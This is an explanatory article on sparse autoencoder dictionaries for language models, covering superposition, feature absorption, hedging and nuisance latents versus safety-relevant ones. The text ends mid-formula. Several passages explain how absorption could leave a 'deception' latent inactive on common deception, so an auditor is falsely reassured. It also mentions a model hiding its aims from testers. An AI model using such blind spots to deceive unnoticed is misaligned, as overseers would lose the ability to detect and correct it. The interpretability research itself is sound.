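# Nuisance features in sparse autoencoder dictionaries and how they are told apart from safety-relevant ones

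## How a feature dictionary works, and what counts as a nuisance feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a short list of active units from a large dictionary. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, turned to SAEs because a language model's individual neurons are hard to interpret. They call each unit in the dictionary a latent. A latent has a value at every token (a word or piece of a word), and researchers name it after what the text has in common where that value is high.

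Most of the resulting names refer to ordinary things, such as a bridge, a country or a position in a list. A few latents seem to concern biological weapons, deception or the refusal of a request, and these interest people who work on AI safety. But a latent can respond strongly to dangerous text because it tracks a word, tone or grammatical form that happens to accompany the danger. The term "nuisance feature" is adapted from "nuisance parameter", which statisticians use for a quantity they must account for but are not interested in.

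### The residual stream and superposition

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads the vector through a linear map and adds its output back in. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, and the matrices that read and write it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Finding what the stream holds about a concept, such as knives, therefore means looking for a direction in that space.

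Neurons inside the layers do have fixed coordinates, but they are often no easier to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic.

The superposition hypothesis, as set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), offers an explanation. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model could therefore store more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and allowing some overlap. This overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes its neighbours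 look slightly active too. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present, because overlapping features then seldom occur together.

Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to see whether they would store more features than they had dimensions. One network had five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, works out the interference in such a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so when two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, reading off either one gives 1.31 (1 plus the cosine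 of 72°) instead of 1.

Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far this carries over to real networks, and researchers still dispute whether dictionary directions are a model's own units. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) nonetheless argued that if the hypothesis holds and activations are sparse sums of feature directions, one might recover the features by searching for a set of directions that can rebuild every activation vector from just a few of them.

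Much of this literature uses "feature" both for a unit of the dictionary and for what that unit represents. It is safer to call the unit a latent and to use "feature" only for the property that people take the latent to represent, since they can be wrong about it.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder takes a residual-stream vector x and computes one value for each latent:

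f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each row of the matrix W_enc holds the pattern for one latent, and the bias b_enc shifts the latent's threshold. The function σ is commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b_dec + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here d_i is the direction that belongs to latent i, and all the d_i together make up the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, averaged over a large sample of tokens. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this one on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model of the AI company Anthropic:

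L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The squared term measures reconstruction error. The sum is a sparsity penalty. Any activation adds to the loss, so most latents end up at zero on most tokens. The coefficient λ sets the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero.

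A toy case shows the parts at work. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the dictionary three latents, "knife", "cooking" and "threat", with directions 120° apart:

- d_knife = (1, 0)
- d_cooking = (−0.5, 0.87)
- d_threat = (−0.5, −0.87)

In this example, the encoder uses the same three directions as its patterns, all biases are zero, and λ is 0.1. When the model reads a shop catalogue that lists a knife, its vector is x = (1, 0). The dot products of x with the three patterns are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. The reconstruction is exact, so the loss is just the penalty of 0.1.

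In a recipe that calls for a knife, "knife" and "cooking" are both present at strength 1, so x is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The right two latents activate, but at half the correct strength. The reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), the squared error is 0.25 and the loss is 0.35. Raising every bias to 0.5 would correct the recipe's activations to 1, 1 and 0, but "knife" would then activate at 1.5 in the catalogue entry, which is too high. With the penalty included, the higher bias gives a lower average loss only if recipes make up more than two thirds of the text, so even in this small example, what the latents do depends on the mix of training text.

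Real dictionaries are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token (the average L0), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The loss does not measure whether latents are meaningful or related to harm. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and still have no interesting structure. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that the latents mean anything, and someone has to examine them to find out.

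### How people read a latent

To name a latent, researchers usually start by collecting the passages on which it is most active. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the top 20. For one latent, the strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges and other tourist attractions. A name based on the strongest activations fits the weaker ones less well.

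Nobody can interpret millions of latents by hand, so researchers use a language model. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced this method in 2023 and applied it to the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a small model. Most of the explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000 neurons reached a score of 0.8. An appendix to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version for dictionaries. GPT-4 receives five strongly activating text fragments, with the activation at each token, and proposes an explanation. GPT-3.5 then uses the explanation to predict the activations on ten other fragments, five strongly activating and five random. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

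Other versions set an easier task. In *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, a judge model reads the explanation and picks which of 14 passages activate the latent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explaining model the top-activating examples along with examples from every quartile of activation strength. It also includes harder test passages, on which a different latent with a similar direction is active.

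A poor explanation can still score well. Gao and colleagues recall a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored highly because the scoring gave more credit for covering the real activations than for excluding everything else. In the same way, a latent that responds only to knives as weapons could be labeled "knives".

The format of the test items can also reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored tests for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries. A judge model had to decide whether marked tokens fitted an explanation, and the site had cropped most activating passages so that the peak activation fell in the middle. A rule that checked only whether the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the judges. Chen had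 to reconstruct the marks, and the few items that could show whether the judges used this shortcut gave no sign that they did. Even so, a high score on such items is poor evidence for an explanation, because a rule that ignores the explanation can score higher.

All these scores concern what a latent responds to and leave out its effect on the rest of the model. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron active on full stops, which might signal that a capital letter comes next or might advance a count of sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked the GPT-2 explanations and found that even the most confident had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

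Researchers learn what a latent does by examining its effect on the model's output. Attribution uses the gradient to estimate how much an active latent raises the score of one next word over another. Ablation removes the latent's contribution, f_i(x) d_i, while the model runs, and researchers compare the output with the original. Steering adds a multiple of d_i to the residual stream or holds the latent at a chosen value. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

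Ablating a latent shows what it contributed on a given text. Steering shows what its direction can do, sometimes in states the model would never reach on its own. Neither can be inferred from the latent's activation. Templeton and colleagues tested a prompt about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution. They called the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it is reason enough to distrust activation strength as a guide to importance.

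### Nuisance features

A nuisance feature is a readable feature that carries no information about the safety question someone is asking, or that only correlates with the answer in the data at hand. The definition needs the question. Consider three texts with the same word in them:

- a recipe: "Take a sharp knife and slice the onions."
- a news report: "A man stabbed two people with a knife on Tuesday."
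- a threat: "Pay me by Friday or I'll come round with a knife."

An imagined dictionary might respond to them like this:

| What the latent responds to | Recipe | News report | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "knife" | active | active | active |
| Cooking | active | inactive | inactive |
| Imperative verbs | active | inactive | active |
| Violence as a subject | inactive | active | active |
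| A speaker threatening someone | inactive | inactive | active |

If the goal is to detect whether a text contains a threat, the last row is the target. The other rows can all interfere with that, for different reasons.

The cooking latent is an example of a latent for unrelated everyday content. Trained dictionaries contain many of these, such as the latents for Rwanda, brain science and Margaret Thatcher that Templeton and colleagues show. Such latents clutter search results, but a reader can usually dismiss them at a glance.

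A surface cue is harder to dismiss, because whether a latent works as one depends partly on which texts are compared. Suppose a researcher collects threats that all mention knives and compares them with harmless texts about gardening. The "knife" latent will separate the two groups perfectly. If the researcher then adds recipes to the harmless group, much of the separation disappears. The imperative latent likewise looks like a threat detector when threats are compared with news reports, but looks useless when they are compared with recipes.

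General machinery latents represent position, punctuation and grammar, which a model needs for any task. Templeton and colleagues found latents for particular positions in a list, regardless of the list's contents, and reported that the most active latents on a prompt often related to syntax, punctuation or specific words. Ablating such a latent may well change how a model responds to a threat, but it may also change how the model responds to a request for a recipe, in which case the researcher learns little about safety from the effect.

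Finally, some latents are artefacts of training the dictionary. The clearest example is dead latents, which stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, and 7% in their largest SAE with them. Dead latents don't mislead anyone, but feature absorption can. In feature absorption, a general latent stays inactive on cases that a more specific latent covers. If a "kitchen knife" latent covered the recipes, the general "knife" latent would be active only on the stabbing and the threat, and would look like a latent about violence.

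It can be hard to tell whether a latent is an artefact of training or reflects something in the model. Many researchers suspected that dense latents, which are active on a large share of all tokens, were artefacts. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the subspace that these latents occupy, retrained the SAEs, and found that far fewer new dense latents appeared. This suggests that dense latents reflect something in the residual stream itself. A dense latent may still be a nuisance when the question is about threats, but it is probably not noise.

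### Three senses of "safety-relevant"

The term "safety-relevant feature" has no fixed meaning either. In its weakest sense, it means a feature that represents harmful subject matter, such as the violence latent, which activates as readily for the journalist as for the blackmailer. *SAFER* (2025), a study of the reward models that score a language model's answers during training, uses roughly this sense to select latents. It takes the latents whose activation differs most between preferred and rejected responses, has GPT-4o rate their relevance to safety, and keeps those rated five, the top score.

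In another sense, the feature tracks the model's assessment of a request. Suppose one user asks for a summary of the stabbing report and another asks for help making the knife threat more frightening. Both requests involve violence, but a latent that tracked the assessment would be active only on the second.

In the remaining, causal sense, the feature helps to produce a behaviour such as refusal or deception. It is part of what researchers call a safety circuit, the connected components that together cause the behaviour. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude how to synthesise methamphetamine and looked for the latents that contributed to the word "cannot" in its reply. A general harm latent, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse, had the highest attribution. That latent is safety-relevant by subject matter, and the attribution is some evidence that it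 helps to cause refusal. Testing whether it tracks the model's assessment of the request would need a comparison such as the one between the two users. Templeton and colleagues also warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

Whether a latent is a nuisance depends on the question being asked. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, found that amplifying a latent for imperative verb forms made a model refuse harmful requests that it had previously answered. That latent helps explain what drives refusal, but it is a nuisance for judging whether a request is harmful, since recipes are also full of imperatives.

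Whether the "knife" latent is a nuisance also depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to detect threats should set it aside. But if a model refuses to tell a cook how to sharpen a knife, and ablating the latent makes it answer, then someone investigating needless refusals would want to find that latent.

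## Why dictionaries favour common content and surface cues

The SAE loss is an average over tokens, so a latent lowers it only in proportion to how often its feature is present. If a feature has strength s and is present on a fraction p of tokens, a latent for it lowers the average squared error by at most about p·s². Suppose a feature for recipe instructions is present on one token in 10,000, and an equally strong feature for a particular nerve agent on one in 100 million. The recipe latent then lowers the loss 10,000 times as much. The loss doesn't depend on how dangerous the content is, so the nerve agent latent would lower it as much only if its feature were 100 times as strong.

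### How common a concept must be

Templeton and colleagues measured how much a concept's frequency affects whether it has a latent in their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave the model a prompt naming it, noted the five most active latents on the last token, and had Claude write an explanation of each. A human rater then judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. For example, a latent whose explanation mentioned only mid-20th-century physicists would not count as a latent for Richard Feynman.

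They compared the results with how often each name occurred in text resembling the SAE's training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of getting a latent at a frequency slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of latents that are not dead. The large dictionaries had many dead latents, which makes N much smaller than the advertised size:

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Alive | Frequency for an even chance |
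|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | about 1 token in 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | about 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | about 1 in 12 million |

A concept's chance of getting a latent rises gradually with its frequency, so some rarer concepts get one and some more common concepts don't. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

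Broad harmful subjects such as violence and drugs are common enough in ordinary text to pass this threshold easily, and the general harm latent in Claude is one example. More specific subjects may be too rare. The nerve agent, at one token in 100 million, is about eight times too rare for the largest of the three dictionaries. If 65% of latents were again dead, a dictionary would need nearly 290 million latents to give the nerve agent an even chance of having one. Some of what safety researchers most want to find, such as a model hiding its aims from its testers, may be just as rare in SAE training text.

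A model can know a concept that has no latent in its dictionary. Claude could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. A model can also represent a specific thing by combining general features. In their example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. A nerve agent might likewise appear as a combination of latents for toxicity, organic chemistry and the military. Each of these would look like a nuisance feature to someone searching the dictionary for chemical weapons.

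The rule comes from nouns counted by string search, although the count for the element "lead" also includes the verb. None of the concepts was a behaviour. String search can't count instances of deception, so applying the threshold to it is a guess, though the argument from the loss gives some reason to expect a similar pattern.

### Feature absorption

Even when a concept has its own latent, that latent can fail to activate on particular texts if a more specific latent absorbs those cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using the first letter of a word, which anyone can check.

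They worked with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs trained on it. They gave the model a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that learns from labelled examples, on these activations. They then looked for the latent with the encoder pattern most similar to each letter's probe. No SAE matched the probes' accuracy.

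One latent looked like a good detector of words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of S-words it caught with the share of its activations that were correct, was 0.81 out of 1. But it was inactive on "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A different latent, for variants of the word "short", was active instead. The second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it was about five times as active on "short" as the first latent usually was on S-words. It therefore added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

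Chanin and colleagues used ablation to check that the model relied on the "short" latent when choosing a letter. Ablating this latent affected the choice far more than ablating any other. The effect disappeared when they first removed the part of the latent's direction shared with the probe. The information about the letter was therefore passing through a latent that anyone browsing the dictionary would have labelled "short".

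Their proof shows why training produces this. Let f₁ be the general feature ("starts with S") and f₂ the specific one ("short"), both with strength 1 and at right angles, and suppose that f₂ never occurs without f₁. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, and give the two latents these weights:

- general latent: encoder f₁ − δf₂, decoder f₁
- specific latent: encoder f₂, decoder f₂ + δf₁

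On a word with only f₁, the general latent has the value 1 and the reconstruction is exact. On "short", where both features are present, the general latent has the value 1 − δ and the specific latent 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

This is exact for every δ, but the total activation falls from 2 to 2 − δ. The sparsity penalty is therefore lowest at δ = 1, where the general latent is inactive on "short".

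The same calculation applies to deception. Suppose that out of 100 tokens, two involve general deception and one involves accounting fraud, which is also deception. Without absorption, the activations add up to 4 (one for each general case and two for the fraud). With full absorption they add up to 3, and the reconstruction is just as good. The proof counts only activations, but the loss that Templeton and colleagues used also multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction. The merged direction has length √2, so the total with absorption becomes 3.41, a smaller reduction that still favours absorption.

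Chanin and colleagues trained a four-latent SAE on four artificial features. It recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently, but showed absorption when a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one. Absorption also appeared when the specific feature occurred with the general one only 95% of the time and alone otherwise. In that case, the general latent's value when both features were present dropped from 1 to 0.67.

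To measure absorption in real dictionaries, they looked for words on which the probe was right but all the main latents for the letter were inactive. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent, pointing at least slightly in the probe's direction, had by far the largest ablation effect. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe correctly assigned to the letter. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on Llama and Qwen models. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and those with a lower L0. It is probably an underestimate, because it excludes cases where the general latent is weakly active or where several latents absorb the feature together. The measurement also stops at layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has already moved the letter information to another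 token.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption could cause a latent that seems to track deceptive behaviour to stay inactive in many deceptive cases. An auditor who watched only this latent would take a value of zero as reassurance. The usual way of naming latents would not expose the problem, because top-activating examples show only where a latent is active. The latent would probably miss common kinds of deception most often, because a case needs a specific latent to absorb it, and the frequency rule suggests that common kinds are the most likely to have one. The "deception" latent could then be inactive on ordinary fraud and flattery but active on odd cases. Ablating it would also remove less deception than its name suggests.

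This is still an extrapolation from spelling. Spelling suits the experiment because the absorption rate can't be computed without labels, and every word has a known first letter. For deception, labels are scarce and people disagree about them. The latents an auditor uses to detect deception may therefore be affected by absorption that is hard to measure.

### Feature hedging

Absorption requires the dictionary to have a separate latent for each of the two features. When it has room for only one latent, a different error appears. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces this error to the reconstruction term of the loss. If the two features are correlated, a latent that mixes them gives a lower squared error than a latent that represents only one.

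Suppose a dictionary has one latent for 100 tokens, of which 30 concern only violence, 10 concern violence and contain a threat, and 60 contain neither. Each feature has strength 1 where it is present. If the latent's direction is exactly "violence", it reconstructs the 30 violence-only tokens perfectly but misses the threat in the other 10, and the average squared error is 0.1. If the direction turns about 17° towards "threat", the error on each violence-only token rises from 0 to 0.08, but the error on each token with a threat falls from 1 to 0.45, which lowers the average to 0.07.

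The mixed latent now has a value of 0.96 on a news report about a stabbing and 1.25 on a threat. It would look like a violence latent that is stronger on threats, and steering with it would push the model towards both violence and threats. Raising the sparsity penalty does not separate the two, because every threat here involves violence and the mixture causes no extra activations.

Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on two artificial features to see which relationships cause hedging. When the features were independent, the latent represented only one of them. When they were positively correlated but each could occur alone, the latent mixed them under a low sparsity penalty, and a high penalty could prevent this. When they were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the other feature, and a higher penalty made no difference. By analogy, a cooking latent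 in a small dictionary might include a negative amount of a threat feature.

Testing this in a language model is harder because the true features are unknown. Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and trained it further, alongside a copy without them. If the old latents had included parts of the features the new latents learned, their decoder directions should shift along those of the new latents. They subtracted the shift expected along random directions and called the remainder the hedging degree. It was far higher in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but stayed above zero even at 65,536.

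In one case, a single added latent became active on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most to it was for "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use. That latent had been representing part of the more specific feature.

Because of hedging, a concept below the frequency threshold may still be partly represented in the dictionary, mixed into the latents for whatever commonly accompanies it. For a request about weapons, that might be the imperative mood or the phrase "how to make". The resulting latent would mostly represent wording but also contain a little of the harm. It would correlate with harmful requests partly because of the harm and partly because of the wording, and its top examples would mostly show the wording. Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging is one reason SAEs do worse than simple probes at detecting concepts, but they have not measured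 how much of the gap it explains. They also tested only SAEs with up to 65,536 latents and models with up to two billion parameters.

### The effect of a wrong L0

Even a wide enough dictionary can mix features if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that setting this number (L0) incorrectly leads to incorrect features, and a small calculation shows how this can happen when L0 is too low.

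Suppose that out of 100 tokens, 20 contain only an imperative, 20 only mention a weapon and 10 do both. The dictionary has a latent for each feature, but a TopK rule allows only one active latent per token. If each latent represents only its own feature, the SAE loses one of the two features on every joint token, for an average squared error of 0.1. If the imperative latent turns 22.5° towards "weapon", the average falls to 0.06. The imperative latent is then active on the joint tokens, and the weapon latent is not. The example is symmetrical, so the roles could equally be reversed. The joint tokens are the ones that might be requests for a weapon, so the weapon latent would fail on the texts that matter most.

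Measurements on real dictionaries suggest that the effect is modest in ordinary conditions. In the hedging experiments, one type of SAE showed somewhat more hedging at very low L0, but width mattered much more. In the first-letter experiments, latents at low L0 tended to be rarely wrong when active but missed many words, while those at high L0 tended to be wrong more often but missed fewer words. The best balance came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers of Gemma and 50 to 100 in the later ones. The best L0 also varied by letter, so it is doubtful that any single L0 suits every feature in a dictionary.

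### Why a stable cue survives sparse coding

Absorption and hedging both result from features that occur together. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, describe a bias towards surface cues that would exist even in a dictionary with neither fault. Their subject is text in which a model reasons step by step. Such text often contains the same few words, such as "wait", while the reasoning itself differs from one passage to the next. They write the activation as

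h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of the cue. The vector g stands for everything that varies, spread evenly at random over k − 1 other directions. Its average squared length is 1, so b² is the average energy (squared length) of the varied part. All k directions are at right angles, and the dictionary contains every one of them. The code z is then chosen to minimise

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the columns of W are the k directions and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z.

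Because the directions are at right angles, the problem splits into a separate one for each coordinate. The solution moves each coordinate towards zero by λ/2, and any coordinate smaller than λ/2 becomes exactly zero. The cue sits in a single coordinate and keeps the value a − λ/2. The energy of the varied part is divided among k − 1 coordinates with a typical size of b/√(k − 1), and once this is small compared with λ/2, most of them vanish. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected energy recovered from the varied part is at most

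b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The quantity u is the cut-off λ/2 divided by the typical size of a coordinate. Take a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, so that the cue and the varied part have equal energy and the cut-off is 0.1:

| | 100 varied directions | 900 varied directions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of one coordinate | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| u | 1 | 3 |
| Upper bound on energy recovered | 48% | 0.3% |
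| Exact energy recovered | 15% | 0.04% |
| Value kept by the cue | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The exact values show that the bound is loose. With 900 directions, only two or three coordinates remain on a typical token, and they differ each time. The cue keeps 81% of its energy in both cases. A comparison of texts with and without reasoning would then find that the latent for "wait" reliably separates them.

A similar result holds for TopK dictionaries. With K active latents and k directions, the expected share recovered from the varied part is at most K/(k − 1) · (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2). For K = 10, the bound is 19% at 900 directions and 2% at 10,000. The dictionary retains the cue whenever it is larger than all but a few of the other coordinates.

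The assumptions simplify the argument but limit what it can establish. A real dictionary has many more latents than dimensions, so its directions cannot all be at right angles, and an encoder only approximates the ideal code. The theorem also takes the dictionary as given, so it does not cover how training chooses the directions. Real variation is unlikely to be evenly spread either. If people phrase a threat in a few common ways, each could be frequent enough to get its own latent. Ma and colleagues call the model intentionally simplified and use it to motivate experiments on trained dictionaries.

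The theorem applies only to varied concepts, meaning those a model spreads over many directions. Its most important gap is that it gives no way to find out whether harm and deception are varied. If a model represents "this request is harmful" by the same direction however the request is worded, that direction is itself a stable v₁ and survives just as the word "wait" does. The theorem makes it plausible that latents capture surface cues, but only experiments on a particular latent can show that it does.

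### Nested and domain-specific dictionaries

Making a dictionary wider reduces hedging but increases absorption. Bussmann and colleagues proposed the Matryoshka SAE in 2025 to reduce absorption. Its latents are in a fixed order, and training adds up the losses of several nested dictionaries, such as the first 128 latents, the first 512 and so on up to the full set, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own. A general latent in the smallest dictionary therefore has to fire on "short" even if a larger dictionary has a specific latent for it, because the smallest dictionary's reconstruction would otherwise be worse.

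However, Chanin and colleagues show in the hedging study that the inner dictionaries hedge more because they are very narrow. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to a general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so they gave each nested loss a weight and looked for a balance between the two effects. In a toy case with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary made the errors nearly cancel.

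They then trained five-level dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B, with ten random starts for each setting. Weighting each level at about 0.75 of the next larger one kept absorption low and gave better results than a standard or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on several benchmark measures, including how well a few latents could classify a concept. A measure of how well one can remove a spurious concept improved at higher weights instead, but a closely related measure did not, and they could not explain the difference. They also show that a single weight cannot always balance every pair of features. Reweighting the levels also does not make a rare concept more frequent, which further limits its use for safety work.

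Training a dictionary on text from a chosen domain makes that domain's concepts more frequent. If the threshold carries over, a concept that occurs about once in 65,000 tokens has an even chance of having a latent in a dictionary with 65,536 live latents. The nerve agent would have to be about 1,500 times as common in the training text as it is in general text, which a collection of documents on chemical weapons could easily achieve. It is unclear whether this would work. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text very similar to the model's own training data, so they could not tell whether a concept lacks a latent because it was too rare in the SAE's training text or in the model's. More domain text for the SAE can help only with the first cause.

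A narrow collection of documents can also distort what the latents represent. In the single-latent experiments, the decoder's bias term, which is added at every token without affecting sparsity, represented part of any feature that had no latent. If every document concerned weapons, the bias could represent "weapons" and leave the latents to represent differences between the documents, such as their format or legal phrasing. Mixing in harmless text on similar subjects would be a sensible precaution.

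Training a dictionary on domain data does not necessarily stop its latents from responding to surface cues either. One of the dictionaries that Ma and colleagues examined had 65,536 latents and had been trained on chat logs and reasoning traces for use with a reasoning model. They picked the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from other text. Inserting a few associated words into ordinary text raised the activation of 77 of these latents with one dataset and 59 with another. Across all their models and dictionaries, the number ranged from 45 to 90.

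## What the features in trained dictionaries respond to

If the loss favours common content and surface cues, trained dictionaries should be full of latents for them. Researchers have checked this by browsing dictionaries, testing latents for particular properties, and having a language model classify random samples of latents. The results mostly match the prediction, although the share of latents counted as meaningful depends heavily on how "meaningful" is defined.

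### Everyday latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found many latents for famous people, including Richard Feynman, Amelia Earhart and Rosalind Franklin. Latents for countries often activated on descriptions of a country as well as on its name. Other latents marked elements of code syntax, and displaying them together resembled the syntax highlighting in a code editor. The latents chosen for Python also worked to some extent on Java, but not on Haskell, a more distant language.

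Some latents were broader. One for transport infrastructure was active on trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. Another was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python function and on similar bugs in two other languages, but not on typos in English prose. It was also active on division by zero, so the researchers labelled it "code error". When they held this latent at a high value, the model reported an error in correct code.

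To check such labels, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well the text matched the latent's description for about 1,000 activations of each of four latents. It rated the strongest activations as highly consistent with the descriptions and the weaker ones as less so. Weak activations of the transport latent, for example, included instructions about which holes to use for a mechanical part. The team had picked these four latents because they were easy to describe, but random latents were also more specific than random neurons.

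These ratings measure specificity, or whether the concept is present when the latent is active. Sensitivity, or whether the latent is active when the concept is present, was harder to measure because doing so requires an unbiased supply of text about the concept. As a basic check, the researchers gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent was the most active each time. Absorption reduces sensitivity, which an auditor needs as much as specificity.

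Even a single word can activate several latents. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active latents were for:

- the Golden Gate Bridge
- the word "bridge" in several languages
- words in phrases that include "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- famous landmarks

Three of these five latents respond to wording. The same thing happened when the model had to complete "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". The latents with the largest effect on its preference for "sad" over "happy" represented sadness and a need to be alone. Apart from some that respond to the start of any text, the most active latents represented the need to be alone, the "be" in "want to be" and the word "alone".

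Templeton and colleagues' list of safety-relevant latents covers unsafe code, bias, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), deception, power-seeking, and dangerous or criminal information. They support the list with top-activating examples and steering experiments, but they describe these latents only as plausibly useful for safety and say they have not shown any to be useful in practice. They also do not think the existence of such latents should change anyone's view of how dangerous a model is. They suggest that a satisfactory analysis would probably have to examine the circuits these latents belong to.

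One latent on the list was active on discussions of software backdoors. It was also active on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive, even though the SAE had been trained only on text. This suggests that the latent represents something like covert access, not just a surface cue. Its subject matter is relevant to safety, but the examples don't show that it tracks anyone's intentions. It would presumably be active for someone shopping for a hidden camera as well as for someone planting a backdoor.

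### Dense latents

Dense latents are harder to recognise as nuisances, because their top-activating examples often have no obvious subject in common. Sun and colleagues examined latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. They identified six types and wrote an automated test for each:

| Type | What it follows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 in either direction |
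| Context-binding | The current topic, whatever it is | When steering changes the topic of the model's continuation, the change is in the intended direction more than 75% of the time |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | A score above 0.2 for how far the encoder pattern lies in the ten directions that the output layer uses least |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes most, or suppresses most, start with the same character |
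| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | The word class predicts whether the latent is active with an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect |
| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's value cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can go either way from zero. Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score:

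s_i = max over j ≠ i of sim(e_i, e_j) · sim(d_i, d_j)

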